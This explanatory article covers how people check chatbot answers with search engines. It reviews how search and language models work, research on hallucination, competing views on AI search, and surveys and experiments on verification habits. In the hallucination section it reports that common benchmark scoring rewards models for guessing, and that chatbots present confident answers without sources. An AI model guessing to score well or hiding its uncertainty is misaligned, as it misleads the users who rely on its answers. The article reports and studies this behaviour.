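# Using search engines to check chatbot answers

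## Search engines, chatbots and what it means to check an answer

Many people who doubt a chatbot's answer look it up in a search engine. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, writes a new reply to each question. An older kind of search engine ranks and links to pages that other people have published, so the user can compare the chatbot's answer with documents that existed before the question was asked. For most everyday questions, this comparison is the only check on an answer before someone acts on it.

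### How a conventional search engine works

The web has no central register of pages, so a search engine has to find them. Google calls this stage crawling in its guide for website owners. Automated programs follow links from pages Google already knows to new ones and download their text, images and video. Crawling misses a good deal because site owners can forbid it and many pages are behind a login. The next stage is indexing. Google analyses each page, groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one. It may then store the information in its index, a database spread over thousands of computers, but it does not guarantee that it will index any particular page. When someone types a query, Google searches the index and ranks the matching pages using hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. The searcher sees a list of titles,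 each with a short extract called a snippet.

Google aims to put the most relevant and highest-quality pages first, and it does not accept payment to rank a page higher. But it does not describe checking whether individual sentences on a page are true. Readers have to choose a link, open it and decide for themselves whether to believe what it says.

A conventional search engine returns ranked links and writes no answer of its own. Google still offers link-only results under its "Web" tab, but on its main page it often places an AI Overview, an AI-written summary, above the links. Popular Science observed in 2026 that users of the main page may have to scroll to reach the ranked links, and that sometimes there are none. In Google's AI Mode, a model writes the whole reply.

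### How a chatbot answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in basic terms that the model takes in some text, calculates what is most likely to come next and outputs it. The model acquires this ability in pre-training, when developers fit it to an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public material from the internet, material from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply. Post-training then refines the model. When ChatGPT answers from the model alone, it does not consult any web pages.

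In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. The real thesis is Kalai (2001), *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon. All three wrong titles sound like something a computer scientist might have written, and ChatGPT had the right university and missed the year by one.

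Each of those titles is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the spelling of words, but people's birthdays follow no pattern, and dissertation titles are similar. A model has little basis for predicting such a fact if it appeared only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that after pre-training, a model's hallucination rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

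Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. A typical test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are training it to guess.

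With retrieval, the chatbot fetches documents and the model reads them before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sometimes uses an outside search provider. When it does, it typically rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries and sends them to the provider. It reviews the results, may send narrower queries, and then writes a reply with citations. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein named CCR8 becomes the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". So a chatbot with search may itself be using a search engine, mostly out of the user's sight.

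This helps a great deal. None of the three chatbots in the dissertation test searched the web, but OpenAI now turns search on by default for all its ChatGPT models, and a chatbot that looks up Kalai's thesis will probably find it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, saw the same progress when they looked for hard questions for an experiment. They tried a public collection of questions that search-equipped models had answered badly, and found that current models could answer most of them.

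A chatbot that searches the web can still make errors. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns parents that a model can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix details from several. Kalai and colleagues add that the usual scoring of models still rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer. Users may not notice when this happens. Popular Science points out that a shortage of relevant pages is obvious on a conventional results page, while a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer anyway and present it confidently.

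### Four acts that pass for checking

Cross-checking a chatbot's answer means consulting another source to decide whether the answer is right, for example by typing "Adam Kalai dissertation" into Google. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A student overrelies on ChatGPT by copying its invented title into a bibliography, and underrelies on it by striking out the real title it supplied because a web page gives a different one.

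Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts any reliance beyond what a model's abilities warrant, including delegating decisions that people should have kept. The difference matters for someone who never checks answers but happens to get right ones, because the narrow definition doesn't count that as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* addresses this case with a stricter concept, appropriate reliance, which requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get mostly right answers and still fail that standard.

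A cross-check is most useful when the other source is independent, meaning it is no more likely to be wrong when the chatbot is wrong. Sources that tend to make the same errors can agree on a false answer. Carnegie Mellon's catalogue is independent because a bad guess by ChatGPT doesn't make the catalogue more likely to misprint Kalai's title. A blog post isn't independent if its writer took the title from ChatGPT.

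People use the word "checking" for several different acts, and the dissertation question shows how far apart they are.

The quickest check is to skim the titles and snippets on the results page without opening any of the links. This can fail with Kalai's thesis, because Microsoft Research's website lists it under the wrong title, as Kalai (2001), *Better Computers for Better People*, with the report number and abstract of the real thesis. A user who saw that title in the results would rightly reject ChatGPT's answer but replace it with another wrong one. The order of the results can also mislead. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, review studies of students who took a high position in Google as a sign of reliability and clicked on high results even when lower ones suited the task better.

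Opening a result takes more effort but gives the user much more information. The thesis is online, and its title page gives the title, the date (May 16, 2001) and the report number (CMU-CS-01-132). There is hardly a better source for a document's title than the document itself, provided the user picks the right link.

Opening a link that the chatbot gave is a narrower check. It shows whether the cited page supports the answer, but not what the chatbot left out, since the chatbot chose the page. Sometimes there is no link to open, as with the three invented titles. Even when there is one, it may not be evidence for the answer. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, Gemini's links may lead to content that is merely related to part of a response.

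People may also rarely open these links. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages 199 people opened while they answered six questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers told the chatbot to always supply links, but those links made up only 1% of the pages people visited outside AI tools. The figure might be higher in an ordinary chat window, because participants in this study could also click a button below the chatbot to open Google's link-only results for the same question.

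A user can also check a chatbot's answer by asking a second chatbot. Someone who took ChatGPT's title to DeepSeek and Llama in May 2025 would have ended up with three different titles, universities and dates. The disagreement is useful because at most one of the three could be right, but it does not reveal the real title. A user who stopped at the second chatbot might have picked the more convincing of two invented titles. Sundar, a professor of media effects at Penn State, advises against this kind of check where something better is available. He recommends verifying a chatbot's output with "a non-LLM technology", meaning one without a large language model, such as the classic Google search engine, in Penn State News' *In ChatGPT we trust?*

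### Lateral reading

Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on a site and weighing its logo, domain name and prose. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the site after a quick scan and opening new tabs to find out what others had written about it. This habit predates chatbots but is well suited to checking their answers.

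In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American medical bodies with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Its site looks official and neutral. Wineburg and McGrew scored each person's conclusions about it from zero to two. The fact-checkers all scored two, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students judged the splinter group's site more reliable.

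One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing the organisation's name into Google. He opened its Wikipedia entry, learned how the group began, and found links to a newspaper report and two critical accounts by civil rights organisations. He went back to the article he was judging after a minute and twenty seconds.

The sample was small, and the task was to judge a website rather than a single fact, but the same method works for facts. Someone who finds one title for Kalai's thesis on its title page and another on Microsoft Research's website will learn little by studying the Microsoft page more closely. Both titles have the same report number, CMU-CS-01-132, which Carnegie Mellon issued. The university's *Computer Science Technical Reports 2001* lists that report as "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning", which settles which title is correct.

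There is even more reason to check other sources with a chatbot than with a website. A website has an owner and perhaps an "About" page to examine, while an answer from the model alone has neither. Fluency doesn't show that the answer is accurate, since the three invented titles were as fluent as the real one.

### An informal kind of oversight

A person who looks up a chatbot's answer does some of the work of a magazine fact-checker. Someone outside the system inspects what it produced and can reject it, which makes the habit an informal kind of oversight. A magazine editor assigns the article and can ask afterwards how the checker confirmed a given sentence, but nobody assigns, records or audits the check of a chatbot's answer. Yazan and colleagues had to build a browser extension and ask participants to install it to see which pages people opened, because an earlier experiment had relied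 on participants' self-reports.

The user also decides which claims to check, since nobody will look up all of them. One study that Yazan and colleagues cite found claims worth checking in 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations.

Chatbot makers' help pages leave users responsible for checking answers. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises readers to "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source" and to check important information. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* asks users to double-check what Gemini says about people in particular. After GPT-5's release, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would keep telling users to double-check until its product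 was provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain, according to Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*.

These notices are unclear about which kind of checking they mean. OpenAI recommends reliable sources in general, but its practical tips include turning on ChatGPT's own search and visiting the links it returns. Anthropic likewise sends users to the sources that Claude cites. This is the narrower test, in which the chatbot has already chosen the evidence, and neither company's page asks for the separate search that Sundar recommends. It is also uncertain whether a notice changes what people do. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, guidance for software designers, presents Gemini's reminder as a technique that could reduce overreliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and that designers should test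 them on actual users.

In 2024, Google offered a button under Gemini's responses that checked their statements using Google Search. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content and in orange if it found content that probably differed. Google's current help page on Gemini's sources describes a list of links but no such button.

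## Four views on search as a check

Chatbot makers ask users to check important answers, but they don't explain how much a search would prove. People who study or run search engines disagree about this. Some see search in its older form as a good remedy for a chatbot's mistakes, and others say the same of search with AI built in. A third group thinks search is becoming another source of the same mistakes. A fourth view is that most answers don't need checking.

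### Search makes chatbot errors manageable

Sundar, the Penn State professor, recommends checking chatbot answers with a "non-LLM technology" because it works differently. In his 2024 interview with Penn State News, he explained that a language model predicts the next word, while a conventional search engine retrieves existing information. If ChatGPT invents a fact, there is no particular reason a conventional search would find a page that confirms it. A chatbot can therefore be useful without always being right, as long as its users can check doubtful answers elsewhere.

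Sundar gives the example of two New York lawyers who used ChatGPT to prepare a brief and cited bogus precedents. They could have searched for each case by name in LexisNexis, a database of court cases. This kind of check is quick, and it would have been useful even without supplying the right precedents, because the lawyers only needed to learn that the cases did not exist.

He also suggests that users first check whether a reply is specific to their situation, because chatbots often give generic answers to specific questions. If it is specific, he recommends looking for something similar from another provider, ideally one that doesn't use a language model.

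Some users share his suspicion. Yongnam Jung, a graduate student who worked with Sundar, reported that people in their focus groups used ChatGPT to look for information but distrusted the results, which lacked the references that Google and Wikipedia provide. They liked the variety of Google's results and its labels on advertisements. This is weak evidence of a general habit, because Sundar called his lab's study very small and most participants worked or studied in higher education, where they had heard a lot about AI's shortcomings. Their complaint about references also applies less now that ChatGPT cites pages when it searches.

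Even Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI search, accept part of this view. Shah is an information scientist and Bender a linguist, both at the University of Washington. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they consider someone who can describe a film but can't remember its name. A chatbot suggests a title, and an ordinary search on that title immediately shows whether it is the right film. Search works best as a check on questions like this, where the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

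An easy check helps only if people do it. Shah and Bender point to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Programmers can test AI-written code by running it, but the site found that users didn't reliably do so before posting it. Sundar thinks people who turn to ChatGPT because they are in a hurry may also skip the check.

### Most answers are not worth checking

Looking up every claim a chatbot makes would use up most of the time the chatbot saved, and some mistakes matter much more than others. If ChatGPT gets the title of Kalai's thesis wrong, a pub quiz player loses a point, but a student who puts that title in a bibliography may have to explain an invented source to an examiner. On this view, it makes sense for the student to check the title and for the quiz player not to.

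Research on overreliance offers some support. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, uses a framework from behavioural economics in which people working with an AI system weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. Those who engage either do the task themselves, ignoring the AI, or check what it produced. The rest accept its answer to save effort.

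According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people rarely choose an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a clumsy reply could have bad consequences for them. They may also rely less on a wrong answer when the right one is easy to work out, as when judging whether a tweet is positive.

The framework also offers a reason why AI explanations had not reduced overreliance in earlier research. If an explanation takes as much work to check as the task itself, it doesn't make verification easier, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that researchers had studied only a narrow range of effort and benefits, and that explanations could help outside that range. The same reasoning suggests that a warning under a chatbot's reply will do little by itself, since it doesn't make the reply easier to check.

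Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, describes a similar calculation at an earlier stage, when people decide whether to ask a question at all. On Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in April 2026, she said that people consider whether finding the answer is worth any time, and often decide that it isn't (transcript in StationLM's *Google's Liz Reid on Who Will Own Search*, 2026). She argues that AI lowers this barrier, so people ask questions they would once have let go. If so, people care little about many of these new questions, and they are unlikely to spend longer checking an answer than they would have spent looking for it.

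Some answers can be useful even if they're wrong. Reid told the Wall Street Journal's *Bold Names* podcast in October 2025 that some people use AI for brainstorming and want help getting started, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A bad suggestion in a list of ideas does little harm if the user would discard most of them anyway.

The cost-benefit framework describes how people decide whether to check an answer, but it does not show that they decide well. To decide well, they need a reasonable sense of how likely the chatbot is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. A chatbot's confident prose makes the likelihood of error hard to judge. The New York lawyers had a great deal at stake and still submitted precedents that a chatbot had invented.

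### AI search is itself a good check

Reid's case for AI search starts with how much of the web it can cover. AI Mode splits a question into subtopics and sends out many search queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Reid (2025) writes in *AI in Search* that this lets Google "dive deeper into the web than a traditional search". A more thorough version, Deep Search, can run hundreds of searches and write a fully cited report in minutes, while a person checking an answer by hand has time for only a few pages. PPC Land reported that Nick Fox, who leads the Google division that includes search, has said AI Mode may split a request into "tens, maybe hundreds, maybe even thousands" of queries.

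AI can also combine what those pages contain. Reid told the news site Semafor that information had been "fragmented in ways that were difficult to join", according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid*. On *Odd Lots*, she gives the example of searching for a moderately priced restaurant that suits five people, including a vegan and some children. One page may not cover all of this, so the user of a conventional search engine has to put the answer together. Another example is a Hindi speaker whose question has no good answer on the web in Hindi. A language model can draw on pages in other languages and give that person something to check against, which a list of links might not do.

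Reid says people want AI answers and the web together. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes AI Overviews as presenting information "backed up by top web results", with links for further reading. Reid also says Google tries not to show an overview when it expects the quality to be poor.

She makes these points about AI search in general, but they also apply to checking, because she said on *Bold Names* that people go to chatbots and then "come to us to check the answer". In May 2026 she announced that "Google Search is AI Search through and through", in a clip played on the radio programme On Point (*Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*). If people check chatbot answers on Google and Google replies with AI, then AI is doing much of the checking.

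Sundar also sees promise in combining search with a language model. Search can supply the references that a language model lacks, and the model can extract an answer from a page of results so that users don't need the skill to do it themselves. This is a reason to expect AI search to give better answers than a chatbot working from memory, but his reason for preferring a check without a language model still applies.

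Reid is defending a product she runs, and her critics think it leaves readers with less to judge by. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told NPR in a report that GBH (2026) republished that choosing among many results makes her feel in control of which answer she takes, and that she expects that feeling to fade. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, said Google's rankings were always inscrutable to users and that AI would make them even harder to understand.

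Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said on the programme On Point that judging where information came from used to be a large part of looking something up, but Google's AI answers come with small, buried links that people have little reason to click. The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, asked AI Mode during the programme whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good for American democracy. The only link beside the arguments that the rulings were harmful led to an Instagram page, though a separate list included The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center. One question can't show how good the citations usually are, but this one shows why the number of pages a system reads is an incomplete measure of a check, since the reader also needs to know which page supports which claim.

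### Search is ceasing to be a separate witness

Shah and Bender started making their case before ChatGPT existed, after Google researchers and executives proposed search systems that would answer questions as an expert might, instead of listing documents. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) replied that reducing people's interaction with search results could damage their ability to verify information. They accept that a quick lookup may be enough for someone who wants to know the height of Mount Fuji. But someone preparing to climb it has to explore and learn, and benefits from knowing who wrote each piece of advice and why.

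In their 2024 paper, Shah and Bender explain what readers lose when a model writes the answer. With a conventional search engine, readers can open a document, see who hosts it and follow its links to other sources. An answer that a model writes from its training alone may have no source to trace, because it recombines words from many texts. A summary of linked pages is better, but readers may find it so appealing that they never open the pages. Shah and Bender recommend keeping some "friction", a small amount of effort that gives people a chance to question what they find. They grant that showing sources reduces the risk somewhat, and say user studies are needed to learn how often people click through.

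Early on, Google's AI Overviews advised people to eat rocks and put glue in pizza, as Roberts recalled in the NPR report that GBH republished. Bender (2024) argues in *Information Access as a Public Good* that the failures of AI Overviews were silly in themselves but exposed a deeper problem with using chatbots to find information.

A user can avoid AI Overviews by choosing link-only results, but the linked pages may also come from a model. Shah and Bender compare this to a toxic spill that spreads from a river to its estuary. In August 2023, Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock on Facebook, and two friends told her it was fake. The next day she searched Google Images to see what the chicks really look like, and the results prominently showed the same fake and others like it. Sundar advises much the same thing, checking doubtful AI output with a conventional search engine, but in this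 case her friends were a better check than the search.

Shared errors of this kind can also start with people. An American teenager who doesn't speak Scots wrote or edited almost half of the Scots-language Wikipedia. Developers often train language software on Wikipedia, so a user who checked a model's Scots against the encyclopedia could find that the two matched even though both were wrong.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), by Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company NAVER, extends the argument to the whole supply of search results. It describes a collapse in two stages. First, well-written AI pages designed to rank highly take over the top results, and the sources become less diverse. Answers built on those pages can remain accurate, so the loss of diversity is easy to miss. Then poor or deliberately misleading pages enter the results as well. Even in the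 first stage, a reader who finds ten pages in agreement may have far fewer than ten separate sources.

The chatbot and the search engine may also use the same model. In May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. Someone who uses AI Mode to check an answer from the Gemini app may be asking a model closely related to the one that wrote the answer.

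Reid thinks the fears about AI-written pages are overblown. At a conference that Fortune (2024) covered, she dismissed talk of such pages flooding search results. She said on *Odd Lots* that people were publishing junk to attract searches long before AI, and that what matters is whether good pages exist and Google can find them. Google crawls many more pages than it indexes, and it never shows some of the pages it indexes. Reid has also said that AI-generated content isn't necessarily spam. Google has a commercial reason to care about the state of the web, since Reid told Tech Brew that search "is not a useful product if the web is not a thriving product".

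This answers the worry about bad pages better than the worry about shared sources. A clear, accurate page that a model compiled from three others may deserve a high rank and still add no new evidence. PPC Land reports that Google places low value on content that merely restates existing information, but a fluent restatement can be hard to recognise.

Shah and Bender's examples show that contamination happens, but not how common it is. To conclude that agreement means less each year, we would also need evidence that AI-written or shared material makes up a growing part of what people check against. In their 2022 paper, they also claimed that language models do no reasoning, which is hard to defend given later models. Their argument about checking doesn't depend on that claim, because readers may be unable to see where a fact came from even when a model reasons well.

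### Where the views fit together

The cost-benefit view is compatible with the other three because it is about when to check, whatever the method. Sundar could accept the quiz player trusting ChatGPT. Shah and Bender would probably add a benefit to the calculation, because they think people learn from the effort of searching. If they are right, someone who counts only the value of the answer will check too little.

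Sundar's advice also fits much of what Shah and Bender say, because a conventional search engine can be the best check most people have and still be getting worse. All three base their positions on the difference between finding a document and writing an answer, and all three favour using a service like LexisNexis for a court case.

Reid and the two critics disagree most sharply, partly because people use search both to find answers and to check them. A system that reads hundreds of pages may be the best way to find the right answer. But checking a chatbot's answer requires a source that wouldn't have made the same mistake, and even a very accurate system can make it. AI search could therefore be worse than a list of links for checking an answer, even if it is better for finding one.

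Four questions remain in dispute:

1. Do people check? Sundar's remedy depends on users who notice a doubtful answer and look it up. The cost-benefit view predicts that they will do so mainly when an error would be expensive or a check is easy.
2. Does checking work? Sundar expects a search to expose an invented fact, and Reid expects AI to find and combine more evidence than a person could. Bender's search for a baby peacock is a case where looking something up returned the original error.
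3. When does it pay? The quiz player and the student put the same question to the same chatbot, but only one of them has much to lose. The dispute is over how many everyday questions resemble the student's, and whether people can tell which ones do.
4. Does the second source err separately? Sundar's advice assumes that it does, at least for a search engine without a language model. Shah and Bender, and Yu and colleagues, give reasons to think that this assumption is becoming less safe, while Reid trusts Google's ranking to keep finding good pages.

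## How often people check chatbot answers, and what prompts them

In surveys, most people say they check at least some of what a chatbot tells them, usually when an answer looks wrong or a mistake would matter. The estimates vary widely, partly because respondents decide for themselves what counts as checking. When researchers instead recorded which pages people opened, whether someone checked an answer depended mostly on the person, and people checked wrong answers about as often as right ones.

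### What people say

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online about their use of ChatGPT in December 2024 and January 2025. Five people had never used a chatbot and skipped most of the questions. Of the rest, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% selectively, and 11% not at all.

The researchers recruited respondents through their university, LinkedIn and email, and nearly all of them lived in Germany or Switzerland. The respondents were probably better informed about chatbots than most users, since 82% already knew about hallucinations. Ryser and colleagues also define verification broadly, as checking accuracy against outside sources or one's own knowledge of the subject, so someone who reads an answer and thinks "yes, that sounds right" may count as having verified it without cross-checking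 it.

Some respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's output but admitted elsewhere in the survey that they relied on its summaries uncritically. The survey showed people an example of a hallucination, which shook a few of them. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. A reminder like this could lead people to describe themselves as more careful than they usually are.

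Ryser and colleagues cite two other surveys in which people seem less careful. In a global study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In a survey by EY, another consultancy, only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an employee who checks only the important answers could truthfully report both verifying selectively and relying on unverified output.

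Even for health information, most chatbot users in one survey had not cross-checked what they got from a chatbot. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked which online sources people had used for health information in the past year and whether they had cross-checked the information from each. Only 12 of the 63 chatbot users had cross-checked information from a chatbot, while 144 of the 291 search engine users had cross-checked information from a search engine.

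With so few chatbot users, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. The rate may also be low because people don't need to check advice they ignore. Only 30 of the 63 chatbot users said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 184 of the 291 search engine users. But the chatbot users did not seem especially suspicious of what they read, since their typical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness were the same as those people gave search engines.

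Those who did check a chatbot's health information mostly used Google searches and reputable medical websites, with six mentions each. Nobody mentioned asking a doctor, although that was the most common way to check information from a search engine.

*How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026. Seven in ten said they at least sometimes get news from search engines, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. Because the sample represents all US adults, it is much stronger evidence about a national habit than the smaller surveys. But the questions were about news, wherever people had first come across it, so the result doesn't show how many people look up a chatbot's answers.

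Pew also found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). They did not necessarily run a search to judge it inaccurate. They may have already known the story or found the answer implausible.

### What prompts a check

In interviews, people say they check chatbot answers mainly when an answer surprises them or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Both reasons come up in *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) of adults in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. The interviewees shared their screens and thought aloud while they used a chatbot. CNTI chose them for variety and doesn't estimate how common each behaviour is.

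Many interviewees said they made an effort to verify an answer only if they sensed something was off. One person in India checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold trends matched their own thinking. Relying on instinct works only for people who know enough about a topic to find a wrong answer surprising. One interviewee had recently caught a chatbot giving last year's schedule for college football games, and another noticed that all the articles a chatbot linked to were from early 2024. CNTI notes that the people who caught such problems were already well informed about the topic. Someone unfamiliar with Adam Kalai's work would have had no such reason to doubt the three invented titles for his dissertation.

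High stakes can prompt a check even when an answer seems fine. Interviewees who asked chatbots about legal rights or procedures confirmed the answers with government websites or law firms. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of respondents said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the likely consequences of an error. They gave university essays as an example of something they would check, but said they wouldn't check simple facts or matters of no personal importance.

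One of Ryser's respondents had a more careful rule, and was more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a large impact, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. The last condition is important because people who check only when an answer surprises them check least on the subjects they know least about.

Academic researchers have more reason than most people to check, because errors can end up in their published work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them, mostly PhD students, use chatbots for tasks they already planned to do. Each participant worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. The team didn't tell participants beforehand that it was interested in verification, to avoid encouraging it.

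Participants checked most carefully when looking for papers to read, because they wanted to know that the sources were real and reputable. They were less strict when they wanted ideas. Two of them did not check the sources behind a chatbot's suggestions, and one explained, "It's the idea that counts".

Six participants put off checking until they needed to use the information in their own work. This can save time, since much of what a chatbot suggests will never end up in a thesis. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, and cite earlier research showing that information people first take to be true continues to influence their reasoning.

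Participants did not always check after noticing an error, either. Six pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them. One saw that a summary gave the AI model as GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". In line with the cost-benefit view, the same person did check where the paper's data came from, because understanding the dataset was the purpose of the task.

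Knowing the subject sometimes made people check more. Two participants checked because they suspected that a chatbot had attributed claims to the wrong source. People new to a topic often didn't verify anything. One judged an answer useful because it mentioned a research method she had never heard of. Others recognised that their inexperience made errors more dangerous, but still didn't reliably check.

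A successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, looked up a quotation, found its words in the paper, and then accepted the next two without looking them up. A correct quotation is some evidence that a chatbot is working from the right document, but it doesn't show that the next quotation is accurate.

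These observations better explain why people check answers than why they don't. People who quickly decide to believe a sentence usually don't say so aloud, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see most of these decisions.

### Links that reassure, and second chatbots

Cited sources can make people less inclined to check a chatbot's answer. Most of the people CNTI interviewed took links as an assurance that an answer was accurate. They typically judged the answer by the names of the sites, which they saw by looking over the list or hovering over the links. One American said that being able to double-check made it unnecessary to do so.

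A neatly formatted bibliography made some of the academics suspicious, because they had seen chatbots produce references to papers that don't exist. Three participants noticed that a long reply cited at most five sources in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case. Two of them investigated the full list.

When CNTI's interviewees verified something, they seemed to do so most often by comparing two chatbots' answers. They also used search engines, social media and people they trusted. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, but this still relies on the chatbot to choose the references and report their contents. In 2024, Yun and Bickmore's respondents did not mention checking one chatbot with another, but they were describing health questions, so the difference may not reflect a change over time.

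The academics relied more on search. They copied references into Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic papers, to see whether the publications existed. One searched Google for the names of research projects that a chatbot had listed. Neither of the two participants who used Gemini tried its double-check button.

### Recording which pages people open

Interviews and surveys depend on what people notice and remember about their own behaviour. Yazan and colleagues avoided this weakness by collecting browser records from 199 people in an experiment where checking was easy and often useful.

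The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific and asked them six multiple-choice questions. The page for each question showed an answer already written by a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, beside the chatbot's links. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose three questions on which the chatbot would be wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but participants who were shown a wrong answer saw Asian elephants.

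Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a "Web Search" button or use any other source. The researchers first connected the button to a version of DuckDuckGo that shows no AI summaries, but people in a pilot abandoned it for Google, so the researchers switched the button to Google's link-only results. Participants could see which pages the browser extension had recorded and delete entries.

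On each of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or an AI summary. Another 63 never opened such a page, and 54 did so on only some questions. Some people who avoided ordinary pages consulted other AI tools instead, but 28% of participants opened no outside source of either kind during the experiment.

People probably check less than this in everyday life. These participants had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were recording them. Many others had dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension. But some participants may have searched in a separate window to avoid the tracking.

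Counting every opened page as a check can also overstate how much people checked. The extension recorded which pages people visited but not what they read there, and it counted a page of Google results like any other page. The median participant opened only one non-AI page on each question, so some of the 82 constant checkers may have only skimmed a few titles and snippets.

### Why some people checked and others did not

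Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether someone opened non-AI pages. Yazan and colleagues measured trust by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable". In their statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in trust, roughly the difference between an average participant and a fairly trusting one, divided a person's odds of opening a non-AI page on a given question by about 15. People with high trust were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, and they tended to do so when they doubted an answer.

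Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the experiment, but they treat it as something people already had beforehand. The chatbot gave everyone three wrong answers, and people who checked were more likely to find out. Some of them may have distrusted chatbots because they had checked, which would make trust look like a stronger cause of checking than it was.

Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, so there was no sign that they could tell which answers needed checking. The estimated effect for ordinary pages was very close to zero but imprecise. The odds of checking a right answer could have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the odds of checking a wrong one.

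The experiment gave participants little chance to notice errors, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the interviews, in which people said they checked answers that seemed wrong. Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7 on average. The chatbot's wrong answers were also plausible, because the researchers had picked the most common misleading answers from search results. The stakes were ten pence for every question, so no answer mattered more than another. Under these conditions, whether someone checked depended mostly on personal habit. Habit may matter less when people ask about their own health or a subject they know well.

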